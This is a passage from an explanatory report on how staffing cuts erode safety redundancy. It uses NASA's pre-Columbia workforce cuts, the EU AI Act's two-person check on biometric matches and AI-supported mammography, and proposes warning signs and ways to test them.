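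The ladder for managing change is the most relevant to a staffing cut. A company can assess the risks, be willing to drop the plan and consult the people affected, and still fall short of the minimum. To meet it, the company must also work out which skills the change will require, including in an emergency, and train people before the change. A trial period, with the change reversed if near misses show a problem, is one rung higher, so under this method it is good practice beyond the minimum.

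Before making a cut, the company rates its present arrangement and then the proposed one, and changes the plan until the proposed arrangement rates at least as well as the present one. It rates the new arrangement again within six months of the change. It doesn't combine the ratings into a total score, because a good result on one ladder could hide a bad one on another.

The method makes people ask specific questions, which is much better than assuming that the remaining staff will cope. But Brabazon and Conlin tested only whether sites could use it and whether the findings were credible, not whether sites that pass have fewer accidents. They considered the method resistant to manipulation, but a delegate at an industry seminar called it "very subjective and dependent on the auditor".

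It still has no real successor. HSE's *Human factors* page on staffing levels calls it essential guidance for assessments before and after a change. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004) is a user guide that extends it to automated plants. The institute's *Guidance on ensuring safe staffing levels* (2012, reapproved in 2017) has a wider scope that includes maintenance staff and supervisors.

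### Two people by law

The European Union's AI Act requires a second human checker for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

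The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems, so this exception could remove much of the protection.

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the requirements for this category of high-risk AI to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives both dates. An earlier proposal would have tied the start to when technical standards became available, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the final text uses fixed dates.

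A legal minimum protects the second checker from next year's budget cuts, but it can't make the two checkers' errors independent. If both compare the same blurred image with the same suggested face, a close lookalike may fool them both, even if they work separately. An agency could test this by mixing known false matches into the queue and counting how many get past one checker and how many get past two. If the second checker caught almost nothing the first had missed, the agency would still have to keep both until the law changed.

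### Does testing protect unnecessary jobs?

Some tests of a staffing cut are cheap. Working through 15 emergencies and 11 ladders would take about 22 hours at the times Brabazon and Conlin suggest. With eight people in the room at $60 an hour, that is roughly $11,000, or about a week of the $600,000 a year that the cut is meant to save at the invented plant. A six-month silent trial costs far more because the plant gives up $300,000 in savings.

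Waiting can also harm people. MASAI began in April 2021, and its interval-cancer results came out in January 2026. Keeping the second reader everywhere until then would have meant finding about 1,400 fewer cancers for every million women screened than with the AI-supported method, though earlier detection wouldn't have helped all of the women affected. Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark have already adopted AI, largely because of staff shortages, according to ScienceBlog.

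The objection that testing entrenches jobs is strongest when no realistic evidence could pass the test. American railroads make this complaint about the "as safe or safer" standard for one-person trains. A margin like MASAI's 20 per cent can avoid this problem, because it sets in advance how much worse the result may be. At the control group's rate, that meant accepting up to about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for much less reading. People can reasonably disagree about that limit, but it is explicit and a trial can meet it.

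The British method penalises companies for having been careful. Because a change should never lower a plant's rating, a generously staffed plant has to stay that way, while another can remain just above the minimum acceptable rating. A fairer rule would let the first plant move closer to the minimum if the company could show that the plant would stay safely above it.

Companies and unions could also agree on a deadline and a pass mark before the test begins. Without these, the people who run the test can always ask for another six months, and the second operator has good reason to want the extension. If the reduced arrangement passes, the cut goes ahead, and the company finds the second operator other work or pays them to leave.

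## Warning signs that redundancy is eroding

In the 1990s NASA cut its own space shuttle staff by more than half, despite written objections from engineers and advisers. In August 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton about "the biggest threat to the safety of the crew since the Challenger disaster", which had destroyed a shuttle and killed its crew in 1986. Two teams of engineers, one from NASA and one from a contractor, were checking each other's work on every shuttle, and NASA was about to end this double check to save money. Garcia thought it did more than anything else to make the shuttle safer than other rockets.

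The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) recounts that in March 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "mature and reliable" and recommended much less oversight by NASA. The agency's safety advisory panel replied in May that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". NASA followed Kraft's advice and in 1996 signed a contract that put a single company in charge of much of the shuttle work.

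The inspection figures below come from an appendix to the board's report, *Maintenance, Material, and Management Inputs* (2003).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NASA staff on the shuttle | 3,781 (1993) | 1,718 (2002) |
| Contractor staff on the shuttle | 26,310 (1993) | 15,744 (2002) |
| NASA inspections at Kennedy | 44,000 (1989) | about 8,500 (2003) |
| Contractor inspections at Kennedy | 300,000 (1989) | about 140,000 (2003) |
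| NASA inspection points at Marshall Space Flight Center | 49,000 (1990) | 13,700 (2002) |

In July 1999 a shuttle flight had two near misses. A damaged wire short-circuited and shut down two engine computers, and a pin came loose in an engine and ruptured part of the nozzle. *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000), an expert review requested by NASA, found that pins had come loose 19 times before without a rupture, which had made people comfortable with the risk. It also warned that staff cuts had weakened the "second set of eyes" on the work and that some technical areas were "one-deep", with no backup. *Space Shuttle* (2000), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that staff were giving up more of their leave, missing more training and making more stress-related visits to counsellors.

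NASA stopped cutting its shuttle workforce in December 1999. In *Space Shuttle Safety*, Li (2001) told a Senate subcommittee that the agency had added 191 new hires and 33 transfers to the shuttle programme by July 2001. But the accident board counted 1,777 NASA staff on the shuttle in 1999 and 1,759 in 2001, so roughly as many people must have left as joined. Li also warned that training the newcomers could take two years. Kennedy Space Center added about 35 inspectors, then lost most of that increase to retirements and promotions and couldn't replace those who left because of the budget.

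The shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing all seven people on board. Foam from the fuel tank had hit its left wing during launch. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam, including a safety staff that depended on the shuttle programme for funding and seldom challenged it.

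The accident supports some of the warnings better than others. Garcia feared that engineers would miss a mistake while preparing a shuttle for flight. The board found serious weaknesses in inspection, but it called them "unrelated to the Columbia accident". In 2000, the experts had warned about accepting a risk because nothing had gone wrong yet. That warning was much closer, since managers had reasoned about foam the same way they had about loose pins.

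### Eleven signs and how to measure them

The signs in this table come from Columbia and the other cases in this report. Each has an innocent explanation, which somebody should check before raising the alarm.

| Sign | How to measure it | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody records what the second person catches | Plant harmless errors, then compare catches with the log | 20 rejections in 141,127 shuttle inspections | There is little to catch |
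| Duties grow without a workload check | Count simultaneous tasks in the busiest ten minutes | A Texas City operator got a third unit | Other tasks have gone |
| A tool replaces only part of the role | List every task and test who or what now does it | Uber's tablet took notes but didn't watch the road | The rest was unnecessary |
| Several safeguards shrink together | List two years of changes on one page | NASA and contractor inspections both fell | A new design removed the hazard |
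| Temporary mergers become routine | Share of busy hours with jobs combined | The Washington tower's two positions | Traffic really was light |
| Checks lag behind the work | Checks per 1,000 tasks | A software firm's human review rate fell from 89 to 68 per cent | Better-aimed checks |
| Managers treat rule-breaking as a personal fault | Number of people breaking the same rule | Uber caught 18 operators using phones | A few careless people |
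| Near-miss reports fall as activity grows | Reports per 1,000 tasks, compared with alarm logs | Texas City's databases omitted three of eight vent releases | The work got safer |
| Safety posts stay vacant | Median days vacant, compared with production posts | Kennedy's inspectors | Specialists are scarce |
| Safety leads report to whoever owns the deadline | Who sets their pay and budget | Shuttle managers paid for their own safety oversight | They hear of problems sooner |
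| Nothing would bring the role back | Look for a written trigger and someone with authority to use it | The tower had no guidance on asking for relief | Tests showed the role was unnecessary |

Records of what inspectors catch are especially easy to misread. Between October 2000 and March 2003, NASA's inspectors could have rejected work in 141,127 inspections and formally did so 20 times, or about once in 7,000. Kennedy's managers discouraged formal rejections and told inspectors to get the contractor to fix problems instead. The policy may have begun as a sensible attempt to improve relations, because some inspectors had reportedly used rejections as a "hammer" against the contractor. But it also meant that nobody counted the problems, so a manager looking for savings might conclude from the 20 rejections that the inspectors found almost nothing. If 1 per cent of the inspections had turned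 up something to fix, inspectors would have recorded only 20 of about 1,400 catches.

A plant can check its own log by introducing harmless errors. Suppose it introduces 50, and the second operator catches 40 but logs only 5. The operator is doing the job well, but the log shows only an eighth of their catches.

Near-miss reports are hard to interpret on their own because they fall both when work gets safer and when people stop reporting. Suppose a chemical plant doubles its tank transfers from 1,000 to 2,000 a month while near-miss reports fall from 20 to 15. The rate has dropped from 20 to 7.5 per 1,000 transfers. If automatic high-level alarms per transfer have also dropped sharply, the plant has probably become safer, but if they haven't changed, people are probably reporting a smaller share of near misses.

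Redundancy can also be missing when an organisation chart shows separate safety roles, because one person may fill several of them. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, one safety chief held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. Before each launch, the chief ran a safety review that included their own work. Anyone checking for independence should therefore count people as well as roles.

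The number of exceptions to safety rules is another possible measure. After the accident, NASA reviewed its waivers, which allow a shuttle to fly without meeting a particular requirement. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (2005) reports that the number fell from nearly 6,000 to about 500. A drop that large is encouraging, but the total doesn't show how many problems engineers fixed and how many waivers were out of date.

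### Why the signs look clearer after an accident

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was easier to predict than it was. After a tank fire, an old log entry about a wrong tank number looks like an obvious warning, even though the week before the fire it was one of several hundred entries, most of which led to nothing.

Knowing the outcome can change how people read a document, as with the findings of NASA's safety panel. In November 1996, 18 months after warning about complacency, the panel reviewed the new contract and concluded that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. The accident board remarked that these "passing grades proved temporary". If Columbia had landed safely, a historian could have treated the 1996 review as the panel's considered opinion and the 1995 warning as an overreaction.

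Investigators also search far harder after an accident than anyone does at an organisation that hasn't had one. The board looked through more than 50 earlier reports on NASA and the shuttle, so it would have been surprising to find no warning about staffing. In a separate review, 445 NASA and contractor staff examined about 16,500 maintenance documents and listed many problems, including 112 cases in which a system's configuration could damage hardware. One finding concerned the part of the fuel tank that shed the foam, but none of the other problems contributed to the accident. A search on that scale would probably find problems at any large organisation.

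The Columbia accident is weak evidence that the staff cuts made the shuttle more dangerous, because a loss was likely anyway. The board quotes a 1989 estimate by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that the shuttle was between 97 and 99 per cent reliable. The shuttle flew 87 missions between its return to service after Challenger and Columbia's last flight. At 98 per cent reliability, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 87 flights is 1 − 0.98⁸⁷, or about 83 per cent. Even at 99 per cent, it is 58 per cent.

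### What accident reports leave out

Suppose that 1,000 plants each have a 0.2 per cent chance of a serious fire every year, and 20 of them have one over the next ten years. Investigators find that 16 of the 20 had left a safety post vacant for a long time. Whether this was a warning sign depends on how common long vacancies were at the 980 plants that had no fire, which nobody investigated.

| Plants without a fire that had a long vacancy | All plants with a vacancy | Share of those that had a fire | Share of the other plants that had a fire |
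|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 408 | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 800 | 2% | 2% |

In the first row, plants with a vacancy are nearly six times as likely to have a fire as plants without one, so a vacancy is a useful warning sign, although 96 per cent of the plants with a vacancy don't have a fire. In the second row, a vacancy doesn't help predict a fire, because vacancies are just as common at the plants that didn't burn. The 20 accident reports would be identical in both cases.

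A long list of warning signs makes false alarms more likely. If ten signs each occur independently at 30 per cent of safe plants, 97 per cent of safe plants will show at least one and 62 per cent will show three or more. But the signs probably cluster, since one budget cut can produce a vacancy, fewer audits and a heavier workload in the same month. A plant with five signs may therefore have only one underlying problem.

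### Do leading indicators predict accidents?

A leading indicator is a measurement meant to show rising risk before an accident happens. Researchers have focused particularly on safety climate, which is roughly how seriously workers think their employer takes safety. They measure it with surveys and compare the scores with injuries.

*Safety Climate and Injuries*, by Beus, Payne and colleagues, combined the results of earlier studies and found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than safety climate predicted injuries. A poor score on a safety climate survey may therefore partly reflect an earlier accident. The surveys still had some power to predict injuries, but a study that compares this year's survey with past injuries can make them look better at forecasting than they are.

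The timing of the survey matters too. Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, compared a survey at a multinational chemical manufacturer with incidents before and after it to find out how long the survey remained informative. A company that cuts staff needs to ask whether its last survey is still informative, because the cut changes the workplace that the survey described.

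The evidence on other indicators is mixed. Alruqi's doctoral thesis on the building industry, *Predicting Construction Safety Performance*, reports that researchers have found inconsistent links between leading indicators and later safety results. Some inconsistency is to be expected, because companies use the term "leading indicator" for very different measurements, from the number of safety meetings to the results of inspections.

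Predicting injuries is different from predicting disasters. The Columbia board found NASA's protection of its workers "robust and in good health", and staff at one shuttle depot had gone more than 750 days without an injury that kept anyone off work. Yet parts stamped "ground test only" had flown in space. BP's Texas City refinery also had its lowest injury rate shortly before the explosion. Even a survey that predicts falls and cuts perfectly might therefore fail to detect the loss of a second operator.

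The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that isn't responsible for a launch's cost or schedule, independently checks rockets for the US Air Force before they fly. The board reports a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for these rockets, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones, and credits the checks for the lower rate. Independent checks probably explain some of the difference, but the Air Force may also choose more proven rockets or spend more on testing them, and the two rates alone aren't enough to tell how much is due to the checks.

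Nobody appears to have tested the eleven signs on organisations chosen without regard to whether they had accidents. Researchers could avoid waiting for enough new accidents by matching each plant that has already had one with a similar plant that hasn't. Assessors would look for the signs in both plants' documents from the two years before the accident, without knowing which plant had it, so hindsight couldn't influence them.

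If a sign were present at 80 per cent of the accident plants and 40 per cent of the others, a study of 23 plants of each kind would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 50 and 40 per cent, it would need about 390 of each for the same chance. This method could therefore identify strong signs with a fairly small sample, but it would probably miss weak ones. The plants without accidents would also need to open their records, and they would have little reason to agree.

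### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can see some of the signs in jobs and rules. Job advertisements can reveal a vacancy that lasts for months, and companies sometimes announce reorganisations. Anyone can compare successive versions of a published rule, such as the Washington tower's change from "must" to "should". According to a critique that SpaceRef published after the Columbia accident, mandatory achievements at NASA similarly became "goals" when they proved difficult.

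Measuring catches, workload, near misses or checks per task usually requires inside access. Even a published figure may need an insider to explain it. NASA published its rejection rate, but investigators had to interview inspectors and technicians to learn why it was so low. The shuttle programme was also unusually open to outside scrutiny, because Congress had created the safety panel and could send auditors. Private companies face much less scrutiny. X gave an Australian regulator its safety staffing figures only after a legal demand, and outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team or only changed its leadership.

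Companies could publish a few figures every year, such as the number of safety staff, how long safety posts stay vacant and how often a safety objection has delayed work. These would be easy to compare over time and would reveal few trade secrets. Managers could manipulate them, for example by renaming other jobs as safety jobs, so somebody outside the company would need to check them occasionally. A published target for near-miss reports would be worse, because staff could meet it by reporting trivial events.

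### What to do about a weak sign

A weak sign can justify a cheap response even when it doesn't justify an expensive one. In the more favourable version of the 1,000-plant example, 408 plants have a long vacancy and 16 of them will have a fire. The British staffing assessment costs about $11,000 in staff time, so assessing all 408 would cost about $4.5 million. If each plant then spent $100,000 on the problems it found, the total would be about $45 million. Preventing only four of the 16 fires, at $60 million each, would save $240 million.

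Adding a second operator at all 408 plants would cost about $2.4 billion over the same ten years, while preventing all 16 fires would save $960 million. On these figures, a long vacancy is a good reason to send in assessors, but the plant would need stronger evidence before hiring five more people.
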